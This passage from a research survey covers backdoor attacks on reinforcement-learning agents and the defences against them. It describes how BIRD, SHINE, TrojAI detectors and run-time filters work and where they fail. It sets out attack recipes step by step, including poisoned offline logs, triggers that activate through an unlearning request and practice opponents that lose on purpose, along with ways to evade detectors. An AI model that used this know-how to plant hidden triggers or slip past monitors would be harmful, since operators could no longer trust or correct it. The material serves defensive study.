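Here $\bar\eta$ is the average total reward and $\eta_{max}$ is the largest possible difference in total reward. BIRD flags the policy if $\phi$ is −0.9 or lower. For example, if total reward can range from 0 to 100 and the change lowers the average from 98 to 3, $\phi$ is −0.95 and BIRD flags the policy.

Chen and colleagues tested the detector BIRD in nine attack settings, each with five backdoored and five clean policies. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of backdoored policies found with the share of alarms that are correct. The score was 1.0 for a StarCraft team trained with COMA, a policy-gradient method, and 0.909 for Qbert, but only 0.667 for You Shall Not Pass. A detector that called all ten policies backdoored would also score 0.667. BIRD did even worse against BLAST, an attack it was not designed for.

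BIRD's removal method is more convincing. Retraining the agent with the restored trigger often left the real trigger working because the two were not identical, but they activated many of the same neurons. BIRD therefore resets to zero the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the restored trigger, then retrains the whole policy on the environment's real rewards. A penalty limits changes to the agent's normal behaviour. After retraining, the COMA team won 90.7% of its triggered games with the reset and 6.7% without it.

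The table shows game scores and win rates before and after removal. In the triggered games, the researchers added the real trigger to every state.

| Task | Before, no trigger | Before, trigger | After, no trigger | After, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 8 | 320 | 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 19 | 529 | 543 |
| Qbert | 13,488 | 150 | 13,389 | 12,694 |
| StarCraft (QMIX) | 74.4% | 6.5% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
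| StarCraft (COMA) | 93.0% | 1.3% | 89.2% | 90.7% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52.8% | 16.5% | 48.2% | 46.7% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.7% | 22.5% | 44.2% | 43.1% |

Further training on clean games barely helped, raising the triggered Breakout score from 8 to about 11. BIRD recovered most of the lost performance but lowered normal win rates by a few percentage points. Yu and colleagues, who developed BehaviorGuard, later tested BIRD on their own backdoored agents and obtained similar results. Their repaired Breakout agents averaged 478 and 404 points with and without the trigger, compared with 445 for the original agent in normal play.

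BIRD's dependence on the value network is a more serious weakness. An agent doesn't need this network to act, so a supplier can leave it out. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could deliver the backdoored policy with a clean value network, which would remove the signal BIRD searches for.

### Working backwards from failed episodes

A clean test environment may be hard to get. In *SHINE*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car, whose owner would need a third party to build a realistic simulator. Once the simulator was released, attackers could get it too. SHINE instead works in the environment where the agent already operates, where an attacker may show the trigger at any time.

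SHINE starts with episodes in which the agent failed. It uses an existing explanation method, EDGE, which learns to predict an episode's outcome from its steps and ranks the steps by their influence. SHINE then takes the most influential steps and hides as much of each observation as it can without changing the agent's action. In Breakout, for example, if the agent still misses the ball when it can see only a grey square in the corner, the square probably caused the mistake.

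SHINE averages the remaining features to reconstruct the trigger, then retrains the agent in the same environment. As in BIRD, a penalty keeps the agent's behaviour close to the original in states without the trigger. Yuan and colleagues report that 20 failed episodes are enough to identify the trigger.

The table compares SHINE with plain retraining, in which the agent trains further in the environment with the trigger. The trigger appears at random steps in these tests, so the scores are not comparable with BIRD's.

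| Task | Original, no trigger | Original, trigger | Plain retraining, trigger | SHINE, no trigger | SHINE, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.68 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Breakout | 22.3 | 16.4 | 20.4 | 25.4 | 28.6 |
| Space Invaders | 685 | 108 | 639 | 835 | 833 |
| StarCraft (QMIX) | 99.6% | 19.6% | 82.6% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.8% | 17.9% | 27.8% | 49.5% | 48.2% |
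| Run to Goal (ants) | 52.0% | 16.2% | 37.6% | 52.9% | 52.4% |

SHINE recovered the lost performance in all six tasks. Plain retraining also recovered much of it in Space Invaders and StarCraft, because the agent encountered the trigger during training and lost real reward when it acted on it. But in Pong, plain retraining lowered the score without the trigger from 0.68 to 0.29. Part of SHINE's gain probably comes from the extra training, since its Space Invaders agent was about 20% better than the original even without the trigger.

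Retraining an agent on a close copy of the trigger does not always remove the backdoor. FeatureRE, an inversion method for classifiers, reconstructed the Breakout trigger with a fidelity score of 0.96 out of 1, compared with SHINE's 0.997. Yet an agent retrained on FeatureRE's version scored 15.4 with the real trigger, slightly below the original agent's 16.4. Either small errors in the reconstructed trigger make retraining much less effective, or the fidelity score overstates how closely the copy matches.

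Yuan and colleagues also prove that their ideal retraining procedure does not lower the agent's return in the operating environment and that it limits the change in clean performance. These guarantees do not prove that the backdoor is gone, because an agent can improve on average while still responding to the trigger in some states. In practice, the limit on the change in clean performance also depends on identifying which states are clean, which SHINE does using the restored trigger.

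SHINE can find a trigger only after it has appeared, which is a drawback for a buyer who has not yet deployed the agent. Yuan and colleagues call this a postmortem defence and concede that the first failure could be damaging in critical applications. However, SHINE had little effect on clean agents and sometimes improved them, so an owner can use it without first determining whether an agent has a backdoor.

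### The TrojAI detection rounds

Researchers ran all these tests on their own defences, except for the tests of BIRD by Yu and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues. The US TrojAI programme separated design from testing. Its evaluation team trained clean and trojaned models and released some of them with labels. Competing teams used these to develop detectors, then submitted the detectors for scoring on unseen models that NIST kept on its own servers.

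*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how the evaluation team made the reinforcement-learning trojans. The team built a poisoned copy of each environment and found that altering the reward mattered most and was often the only change needed. In Randomized LavaWorld and Colorful Memory, once the agent had seen the trigger, the reward stayed reversed until the end of the episode, so the agent had a reason to keep misbehaving. The best ratio of clean to poisoned training data varied with the environment, the trigger and the attacker's goal.

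The team also tried to get agents to turn against an observer on their own by designing rewards that favoured it. None did, but the team could easily train the same behaviour into agents with poisoned data or imitation learning.

The table summarises the three reinforcement-learning rounds. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

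| Round | Date | Models | Qualifying detectors | Average AUC | Best team's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | August 2023 | 296 | 19 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Colorful Memory | September 2024 | 48 | 17 | 0.947 | 0.981 |
| Safety Gymnasium | October 2024 | 80 | 8 | 0.950 | 0.999 |

These scores are high, especially since the first two rounds used in-distribution triggers. But the averages exclude detectors that fell below a minimum score. The teams also had labelled examples of very similar models to learn from, which a buyer with a single policy from an unknown supplier does not have.

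The detectors were also less accurate on the agents that earned the most reward in normal play, which an attacker would most like to sell. In Colorful Memory, they classified 85% of these agents correctly, compared with 95% of the weaker ones. In Safety Gymnasium, the figures were 84% and 94%, and deeper and narrower networks were also harder to classify. Twelve of the 17 detectors missed the backdoor in one Colorful Memory model, which was triggered by a particular pattern of nine wall colours.

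Even a fairly accurate detector produces many false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 policies on a download site have backdoors, and a detector catches 90% of these but flags 10% of clean policies. It will flag 9 backdoored policies and 99 clean ones, so an alarm is correct only about 8% of the time.

### Weight analysis, trigger inversion and removal

Weight analysis is fast because the defender doesn't have to run the model. According to Reese and colleagues, it works best on small models when the defender has a reference set for comparison. It also suits models an attacker has fine-tuned from a public original, since the defender can subtract the original parameters and examine what changed. TrojAI trained most of its models from scratch, partly to make this harder. Randomly initialised networks end up with very different parameters even when they behave alike, and this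 variation can hide the trojan.

Trigger inversion needs more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, particularly as models grew larger. It did better than weight analysis on models trained from scratch because it tests a model's behavior and needs no reference copy.

Neither approach transfers easily between kinds of model. Teams needed substantial work to adapt a detector from images to text, and in the October 2024 round on instruction-following language models, the detectors scored an AUC below 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

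Clean models can also have "natural trojans", weaknesses that come from misleading patterns in the training data, such as cows always being pictured on grass. Recovering a trigger therefore doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor. The difference may not matter much to a buyer who only wants a safe agent, because an attacker could exploit either.

According to Reese and colleagues, removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance remains an unsolved problem. The programme's methods reduced the threat, but a defender could not be certain that a repaired model was clean. The results for BIRD and SHINE are consistent with this, since repaired agents perform well against the tested triggers but the tests provide little evidence about other triggers.

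### When the assumptions fail

PolicyCleanse and BIRD both need an environment that returns untampered observations and rewards. If the supplier of the policy also supplies the simulator, the simulator may be designed to hide the agent's faults from the buyer. SHINE does not need a clean environment, but it still needs the real rewards to tell which episodes failed.

BIRD and SHINE also assume that each policy contains only one backdoor. An attacker could plant two and let the defender find the more obvious one. The repaired agent would then pass a test with the recovered trigger, although the other backdoor might still work.

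Both groups also tested a patch that moves around the screen and found it hard to plant. Chen and colleagues' moving patch lowered the Space Invaders score only from 580 to 510 in an untargeted attack and to 445 in a targeted one. In Pong, Yuan and colleagues' version reduced the score by 1.2% in an untargeted attack and 30.3% in a targeted one. Both results come from one training method, and a better one might still succeed. Triggers spread over several observations already work in the cloud scheduler, and neither BIRD's fixed patch nor SHINE's averaged one can represent a relationship between successive job sizes.

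The assumption that a backdoor causes a large loss of return may be the easiest to break. BIRD would not flag an agent whose trigger makes it lose half of the possible reward, because $\phi$ would be only −0.5. Chen and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold for agents that are not well trained, but a looser threshold would also flag more clean agents. None of the three methods would detect a data leak that leaves the return unchanged. A buyer who knows which actions are forbidden could instead search for inputs that cause them, though this requires guessing the attacker's goal.

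### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Results from cryptography suggest that some backdoors could defeat every practical detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two constructions for classifiers, both based on standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

The first construction hides a check for a digital signature inside the model. A signature is a string that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input that activates the backdoor, and no efficient way to do that is known. Someone inspecting the network's internals might still notice the check.

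The second construction withstands inspection of the parameters and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple networks with randomly chosen features. The attacker draws these features from a distribution that looks random to anyone without the key. The theorem doesn't cover the deep networks in most reinforcement-learning agents.

Nobody seems to have published a version of these proofs for policies that act over many steps. The signature construction should carry over in principle, because a policy is also a function from inputs to outputs and each step of a test episode is another query. If so, methods like PolicyCleanse that only observe behaviour could not find such a backdoor. TrojAI's high scores are consistent with this, because its trojans came from ordinary training on poisoned data and were not designed to be cryptographically hidden.

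These results limit detection but don't prove that removal is impossible. A buyer could retrain or replace a policy without learning whether it had a backdoor. The attacker also has to get a valid signature, exact to the last digit, into the agent's observation. This is feasible for someone who controls the input directly, but much harder for someone who can only move a few objects in front of a noisy camera.

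## Filtering observations and actions while a policy runs, 2022–2026

A buyer who cannot afford to retrain a suspect policy can leave it unchanged and add a filter that cleans each observation before the policy receives it, or checks each action before the agent carries it out. The buyer can do this without knowing whether the policy has a backdoor, which may be impossible to find out.

### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

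Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, base their defence on the fact that clean observations seldom vary in every direction. In their version of Atari Boxing, an observation is a list of 32 numbers from the game's memory, one of which is always zero in clean play. The attacker sets that number to 255 as the trigger. A defender who resets it to zero at every step removes the trigger without having to recognise it.

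The method finds such unused directions automatically:

1. The defender runs the suspect policy in an environment without triggers and collects $n$ states.
2. The defender computes the covariance matrix of these states, taking their average to be zero: $\Sigma_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j s_j^\top$.
3. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of this matrix give the directions in which the states vary, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ gives the variance in that direction. The defender keeps the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which span the "safe subspace".
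4. After deployment, the filter projects every observation onto this subspace and passes only the result to the policy:

$$a \sim \pi_{bd}\left(\cdot \mid \mathrm{Proj}(s)\right), \qquad \mathrm{Proj}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i\,(u_i^\top s)$$

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Bharti and colleagues prove a bound on how much return the filtered policy can lose under attack. They assume the following:

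- The attacker can change an observation only along the discarded directions. Within that limit, each trigger may depend on everything that has happened so far.
- The backdoored policy is optimal on the states it meets in clean play.
- The policy's action probabilities change by at most $L$ times the distance between two observations.
- Observations, including triggered ones, have an average length of at most $B$. Clean states stay within a fixed range along the discarded directions and rarely take extreme values, as measured by a constant $K$.

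Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If $V^*$ is the best possible clean return and $V_f$ is the filtered policy's return under attack, then with probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$V^* - V_f \;\le\; \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i} \;+\; \varepsilon$$

provided that the number of clean states is at least

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{C\,d\,B^2L^2K^4\lVert\Sigma\rVert_2^2}{g^2\,(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}\left(D+\log\frac{2}{\eta}\right)$$

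Here $D$ is the length of an observation, $\Sigma$ is the true covariance matrix, $C$ is a fixed constant, and $g$ is the gap between the smallest eigenvalue kept and the largest one discarded. The square-root term comes from discarding real variation in clean states, and more data does not reduce it. The $\varepsilon$ term covers the error in estimating the subspace. The trigger adds no third term because the true projection removes it completely.

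A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose that in clean play an agent visits the states (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) equally often. The covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the filter keeps the horizontal axis and discards the vertical one. As in an illustration by Bharti and colleagues, going left earns nothing at first and 1 at every later step, while going right earns 1 once and nothing afterwards. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, going left is worth 99 and going right is worth 1.

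The agent is at (1, 0) and the attacker adds the trigger (0, 3). Without a filter, the policy receives (1, 3), and the backdoor makes the agent move right. With the filter, the policy receives (1, 0) and the agent moves left. The discarded eigenvalue is zero, so the square-root term is also zero.

The guarantee weakens quickly if clean states vary even slightly along the discarded axis. If the vertical coordinate is sometimes 0.1 and sometimes −0.1, its variance is 0.01. With $L = 1$, the square-root term becomes $0.1/0.01^2 = 1{,}000$. No policy can earn more than 100 in this task, so the bound is useless. The filter would probably still work, because it removes the trigger exactly as before.

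The sample requirement is also very large for images. An observation of four 84-by-84 frames contains 28,224 numbers. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an allowed error of 1 and every other constant set to 1, the theorem requires about 2.8 trillion independent clean states.

### A missing tile in Breakout

The assumption about where the trigger lies is a bigger problem than the size of the bound. In the example, an attacker could add (3, 0) instead, so that the policy receives (4, 0). The agent never visits that point in clean play, so a backdoor can activate there. But the filter leaves the point unchanged because it lies on the kept axis.

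Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, repeated TrojDRL's strong attack in Breakout, but used a missing tile in the wall of bricks as the trigger instead of a square in the corner. Tiles disappear throughout ordinary play, so a gap looks normal, although the game's mechanics make this particular gap practically impossible.

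With 32,768 clean samples, the filter removed a white-square trigger from the corner, and the agent then scored higher than in clean play. The filter did not remove the missing-tile trigger, and the agent's score did not recover. Changing the number of directions kept made little difference, even when the filter kept 28,000.

The filter also took several days to run, longer than it took to train the agent. The computation it needs grows with the cube of $D$ during preparation and with the square of $D$ at every step.

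### Looking for the trigger in the network's activity

Vyas and colleagues proposed monitoring the policy's neurons instead, on the theory that a trigger should produce unusual activity even if the observation looks ordinary. The defender needs access to the network but no example of the trigger.

They tested this idea in the grid world from Ashcraft and Karra's experiments, where the trigger is a cross of lava squares. The detector records the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and calculates the range between each neuron's 2nd and 98th percentiles. Each neuron is outside its range 4% of the time in clean play, so on average two or three of the 64 are outside at any moment. The detector flags an episode if the number of neurons outside their ranges exceeds a threshold.

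The best version flagged 92% of episodes with the trigger and 3% of clean ones. However, Vyas and colleagues picked it from nine detectors, each tried at 80 thresholds, so a defender who had to choose the detector and threshold in advance would probably get somewhat worse results. They did not test it on the missing Breakout tile, where the projection had failed. They also give no results for a clean agent that sees the cross, so some of the unusual activity may be a response to the unusual scene rather than to the backdoor.

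The detector classifies whole episodes, and the published results do not show how many steps pass before the count crosses the threshold. Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a human after an alarm, but the alarm might come too late. They did not test an attacker who trains the network to keep its activity within the normal range.

### Correcting actions with BehaviorGuard

BehaviorGuard, by Yu and colleagues, monitors the probabilities that the policy assigns to its actions. In clean runs, the defender records the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each action's probability. At each later step, the drift score is

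$$\mathrm{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

where $p_{t,k}$ is the current probability of action $k$. Suppose there are four actions, each with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Probabilities of 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15 give a score of 1. If a trigger pushes one action to 0.95 and the rest share the remainder equally, the score is about 33.

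BehaviorGuard raises an alarm when the score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean scores. After five alarms in a row, it replaces the policy's action half the time with a reference action, which is the most common action at that point in clean runs. It stops making replacements as soon as a score doesn't trigger an alarm.

Yu and colleagues tested BehaviorGuard against patch triggers in Atari games, BackdooRL in two-player games and MARNet in StarCraft. They also tested Bharti and colleagues' projection on three Atari games. The table gives average scores and win rates.

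| Task | No defence, no trigger | No defence, trigger | BehaviorGuard, no trigger | BehaviorGuard, trigger | Projection, no trigger | Projection, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 465 | 518 | 212 | 221 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 775 | 783 | 282 | 429 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,673 | 1,656 | 902 | 825 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.5 | 18.2 | – | – |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 51.0% | 47.8% | – | – |
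| Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 33.3% | 36.6% | – | – |
| StarCraft (QMIX) | 99.1% | 21.9% | 98.5% | 96.9% | – | – |
| StarCraft (COMA) | 95.1% | 35.7% | 95.3% | 94.2% | – | – |

BehaviorGuard restored nearly all of the lost performance and barely lowered scores in clean play. Projection helped against the trigger but cut clean scores by about half, a much worse result than Vyas and colleagues obtained. Too little data may explain the difference. In their timing test, Yu and colleagues gave the projection only ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps, which yields fewer states than there are dimensions in an image observation.

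BehaviorGuard's results are surprisingly good. In Breakout, inserting its reference actions raises the score from 33 to 518, above the level of clean play, even though these actions depend on the time step and ignore the current state, including where the ball is. One possible explanation is that the Atari games start and unfold in nearly the same way each time, so the reference actions amount to a recording of a good game. Testing the reference actions on their own would settle this, but Yu and colleagues do not report such a test.

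BehaviorGuard was also tested against three harder attacks: one with limits on the altered rewards, one with a patch that moves around the four corners of the screen, and one triggered by a sequence of actions in a cooperative game. It recovered 95% to 109% of the lost performance, compared with 64% to 82% for BIRD and 72% to 88% for SHINE.

BehaviorGuard detected attacks with an AUC above 0.90 on the Atari games. In the two-player games, it caught 88% to 92% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate when it also measured how abruptly the drift changes. Without that measure, detection fell to about half, because an opponent's moves cause a lot of harmless variation in the agent's behaviour.

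BehaviorGuard adds a small delay. After 19 minutes of calibration, 1,000 Atari episodes took 16.2 minutes with it, compared with 13.8 minutes without it and 77 minutes with the projection.

Yu and colleagues leave it to future work to study attackers who deliberately minimise drift. They also warn that the defender may have to recalibrate BehaviorGuard when an agent meets new opponents.

### Scoring unfamiliar behaviour with PolicyGuard

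BehaviorGuard needs the policy's action probabilities, which a supplier may not reveal. *PolicyGuard* presents a detector that uses only the observations and the chosen actions. It relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions come with a variance that grows as an input moves away from its training examples.

The defender collects 20,000 clean episodes of up to 200 steps and trains the model to predict each episode's final reward. The prediction itself doesn't matter for detection, only its variance. If the model had a single reference point, the variance at distance $r$ from it would be

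$$1 - e^{-r^2/\ell^2}$$

where $\ell$ sets the scale. A step at half that scale from the reference point has a variance of 0.22, and a step at twice the scale has a variance of 0.98. The real model uses many reference points, and a recurrent network encodes the steps so far.

The model takes complete episodes as input, but a live episode has no ending yet. PolicyGuard therefore joins the steps so far to the endings of recorded clean episodes, calculates the variance at the current step for each combination, and averages the middle half of the results. Good accuracy required at least 64 recorded endings.

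A theorem in the paper shows that triggered steps have higher expected variance than clean ones, but it assumes that triggered steps lie farther from the reference points, which is most of what a defender would want to prove. The experiments are better evidence. For individual steps, the AUC averaged 0.856 against patches in three Atari games and 0.859 against BackdooRL in four two-player games. The lowest result was 0.766, in the ant race.

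PolicyGuard also works against backdoors that don't come from training. A supplier who keeps the code secret can attach a separate losing policy and switch to it when the trigger appears. PolicyGuard averaged 0.868 and 0.878 against this attack on the two kinds of trigger, while Neural Cleanse, PolicyCleanse and two run-time defences designed for classifiers did no better than chance.

On Q-Inception, a more recent attack, PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with false alarms on about 10% of clean steps. It has no built-in response to the steps it flags, so these tests do not show how much return it would preserve. The paper suggests switching to a safe default action when a step is flagged.

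PolicyGuard is the only one of these three detectors whose developers tried to defeat it. In two-player games, their attacker chose malicious actions whose variance matched that of normal play. The agent did not learn the backdoor until the poisoning rate exceeded 40%. Above that rate, it played noticeably worse without the trigger, and its variance rose well above normal. In Breakout, the attacker designed a patch to minimise the variance, but a model retrained on the new policy still had an AUC of 0.837. These results are encouraging, but they cover only three games, and a different attack might do better.

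### Searching ahead with Plan2Cleanse

*Plan2Cleanse* treats backdoor detection as a planning problem. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that builds a tree of possible action sequences, simulates their outcomes and spends more time on the promising branches. A defender can use it to look for sequences that make an agent fail, which suits triggers that only work when several events happen in the right order. The framework also tries to neutralise the backdoor without retraining the policy.

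However, searching takes time, and *PolicyGuard* groups Plan2Cleanse with SHINE as a defence that needs later steps to assess an earlier one. Plan2Cleanse is therefore less suitable for stopping the first harmful action.

### How early a filter has to act

Projection can prevent even the first harmful action because it changes the observation before the policy acts. PolicyGuard can raise an alarm at the first triggered step. BehaviorGuard doesn't correct any actions until the fifth alarm, so the agent will usually take four triggered actions first. About half of its later triggered actions will still go uncorrected.

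How quickly a defense must act depends on the task. According to *PolicyGuard*, backdoored agents typically need at least seven malicious steps in a row to fail in Atari games and at least ten in the two-player games, so its tests use only the first four steps after the trigger. In a grid world with lava, however, a single step can end the episode.

An attacker can also exploit the wait for a run of alarms. BehaviorGuard would not correct any action caused by BadRL's sparse triggers, however high the drift score, unless the triggers came in runs of five steps. Yu and colleagues did not test BadRL.

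At PolicyGuard's false-alarm rate of 10%, acting on every alarm would interrupt a clean 200-step episode about 20 times. A defender could instead act only when at least three of four consecutive steps raise alarms. If errors were independent, this rule would catch 74% of the Pong attacks by the fourth step and interrupt about 17% of clean episodes, with each episode divided into 50 non-overlapping four-step windows. But neighbouring steps look alike, so errors will tend to cluster and the rule would filter out fewer false alarms than calculated.

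## Poisoned datasets, partner agents and model components, 2022–2026

In TrojDRL, the attacker changes observations and rewards while the agent trains. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fox in the Henhouse* that an attacker with that much control would hardly need a backdoor. Since 2022, researchers have studied attackers who stay outside the training run and supply only one of its inputs, such as a dataset, or the trained model.

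### Poisoning a log of past behaviour

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed log of states, actions and rewards, and acts in the environment only after training. This suits tasks where practice is slow or dangerous. Developers can download public logs. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who publishes or maintains such a log. The attacker never uses the environment and doesn't know which learning algorithm the developer will choose.

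An attacker might simply add a trigger to some records and lower their rewards. This would make the agent less likely to repeat the recorded actions when it sees the trigger, but it would not teach the agent any particular bad action. Searching the log for bad actions doesn't help much either, because a reasonable policy usually produced it. Gong and colleagues therefore generate the bad actions:

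1. The attacker trains a weak policy on the log, using an ordinary offline algorithm that now minimises the return.
2. The attacker picks 10% of the records at random and asks the weak policy what it would do in each recorded state.
3. In each of these records, the attacker adds the trigger to the state, substitutes the weak policy's action and sets the reward above 75% of the rewards in the log.

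In symbols, a record changes as follows:

$$(s,\;a,\;r)\;\rightarrow\;(s+\delta,\;\pi_w(s),\;r_{0.75})$$

where $\delta$ is the trigger, $\pi_w$ the weak policy and $r_{0.75}$ the 75th percentile of the rewards. Minimising the return would work badly in online training, because a robot that falls over immediately never reaches the later states. The log already contains them.

Gong and colleagues tested nine offline algorithms on three simulated robots and a lane-keeping car. The trigger was a set of three velocity readings for the robots and a small white patch in the car's camera image. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents performed 3.4% worse on average than clean ones, and the trigger hardly affected clean agents. A trigger lasting 20 steps lowered the poisoned robots' performance by 54% to 65%, on a scale from the weak policy's return to the best clean agent's. Spreading 20 triggered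 steps evenly over the 1,000-step episode lowered it by only 13% to 28%, presumably because a robot recovers more easily from one bad movement than from 20 in a row.

The car's average drop of 47% is misleading because five of the nine poisoned drivers scored below 50 even without the trigger, compared with 440 for the best clean agent. The three that drove well lost 9%, 36% and 36%. Gong and colleagues conclude that none of the algorithms is immune, which is true of the averages, but individual drivers differed greatly.

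The developer here has the training data, unlike the buyer of a finished policy, and can run activation clustering on it. The method did poorly on average, but its results varied widely with the learning algorithm. In the driving task, it found every poisoned record with no false alarms for one agent, did almost as well for two others, and found no poisoned records for three. A developer could train several agents on the same data and inspect any suspicious cluster, though Gong and colleagues did not try this. Further training on clean data hardly weakened the backdoor.

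### Activating a backdoor with a deletion request

A developer may test whether an agent responds to a trigger before deploying it. In *UBA-ORL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) hide the response until after this test by exploiting machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training data from a model. A provider may offer unlearning as a service because privacy law sometimes entitles people to have their records deleted.

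The attacker contributes two batches of recorded episodes with the same trigger and the same inflated rewards. The backdoor batch contains a weak policy's actions, as in BAFFLE, while the camouflage batch keeps the original good actions. During training, the two batches push the agent toward conflicting actions when the trigger appears. The attacker then asks the provider to delete the camouflage batch, which removes its counteracting effect on the backdoor batch.

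The table shows how much a ten-step trigger lowered the return in two robot tasks with three offline algorithms. The BAFFLE column comes from Wang and colleagues' reproduction of that attack. The "before" and "after" columns give results before the provider deletes the camouflage batch and after it deletes the batch and retrains the agent from scratch.

| Algorithm and task | UBA-ORL, before | UBA-ORL, after | BAFFLE |
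|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, Hopper | 4.8% | 25.7% | 26.2% |
| TD3+BC, Walker | 4.0% | 25.2% | 11.7% |
| BCQ, Hopper | 19.2% | 45.2% | 20.9% |
| BCQ, Walker | −6.2% | 33.1% | 22.2% |
| IQL, Hopper | 26.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| IQL, Walker | 12.7% | 32.3% | 15.0% |
| Average | 10.1% | 33.5% | 16.0% |

The camouflage works well in some cases and fails in others. On Hopper with IQL, a test with the trigger before the deletion would show a 26% drop in return. On Walker with BCQ, the deletion barely changed the return under the trigger, from 1,822 to 1,777. The percentage drop grew because the return without the trigger rose from 1,716 to 2,654. In all six cases, deleting an equal number of clean episodes had much less effect than deleting the camouflage, which is good evidence that the camouflage was suppressing the backdoor. A faster unlearning method that avoids full retraining also activated the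 backdoor in the three cases tested.

The reproduction of BAFFLE shows that these percentages can differ widely between experiments. Its results for these six combinations average 16%, while Gong and colleagues' original results, calculated in the same way, average about 44%. The two groups used different triggers, and an attacker who cannot see the victim's training has little chance to tune such details.

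UBA-ORL also relies on favourable conditions. Wang and colleagues chose the size of each batch separately for every combination and trained the weak policy with the same kind of algorithm as the victim. The provider must let a contributor delete one batch and keep the other. Wang and colleagues say the attack is impossible if contributors can only withdraw all their data, though an attacker with two accounts might get around this.

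### Practice partners that lose on purpose

Liu and colleagues' attack, SCAB (Supply-Chain Backdoor), starts with a developer who downloads a ready-made opponent for an agent to practise against. The opponent reads only its own observations and makes only legal moves. BackdooRL trained the victim to lose when it saw the trigger, whereas SCAB trains the opponent to lose as a way of paying the victim:

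1. The opponent normally plays to win. At each step, it has a small chance of starting the trigger, which is to do nothing for four steps.
2. It then infers the victim's next moves from changes on the screen, using a separate network that is more than 99.5% accurate.
3. If the victim responds with the four actions the attacker wants, the opponent begins to lose deliberately. Otherwise, it goes back to normal play.
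4. Once it has lost a set amount of reward, it plays to win again.

In Boxing, for example, the losing opponent stops punching and moves its head into the victim's fist. The victim's rewards are genuine, and it correctly learns that taking the four actions after the trigger earns reward. After deployment, an opponent who knows the trigger exploits those actions, and they no longer earn reward.

The table gives results for agents trained with PPO. Success is the share of triggers that produced all four target actions. In the last column, the opponent spent 30% of its steps on the trigger.

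| Game | Network | Success | Return, no trigger | Return, frequent triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | No memory | 34.4% | 15.3 | 9.4 |
| Pong | LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | No memory | 35.0% | 87.6 | 57.1 |
| Boxing | LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 13.1 |
| Surround | No memory | 67.3% | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Surround | LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 |

The ICML 2026 version of *Fox in the Henhouse* reports a peak success rate above 90% and an 80% fall in return from corrupting 3% of the data. In the preprint, only the Boxing agent with memory had a success rate above 90%. Its return fell by 84% when triggers were frequent, but by 9% when they made up 5% of the opponent's steps. Agents with memory were more vulnerable in every game, probably because they can better connect the four actions with a later reward.

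In the preprint, the 3% is the chance at each step of normal play that the opponent starts a trigger. The opponent would then play normally for about 33 steps on average before each four-step trigger, so trigger moves would make up about a tenth of its play, not counting the time it spends losing.

An agent trained against a clean Pong opponent did slightly better when its opponent kept stopping, so the backdoor, not the trigger itself, causes the harm. The backdoored Pong agent without memory scored 15.3 in normal play, compared with 18.9 for the clean one, a drop that a careful developer might notice. Practising against a variety of opponents did not prevent the attack. Another 128,000 training steps against normal players reduced the attack's success rate in Surround only from 83% to 70%.

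SCAB can also use a teammate that plays badly whenever the victim fails to respond to the trigger. This version of the attack had a 42% success rate in four-player Pong.

The attacker's agent must switch between behaviours and track its rewards, so the developer has to run the attacker's code as well as load a network, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who accepts only network parameters would block the published attack, though an attacker might be able to train one recurrent network to imitate the whole routine, as BackdooRL's attacker did.

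### Tampered software and finished models

Retraining a suspect policy from scratch does not remove a backdoor that comes from the training software. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* presents TrojanentRL, which hides the attack in the rollout buffer, the component that stores recent experience for the next update. Every agent trained with the altered buffer acquires the backdoor.

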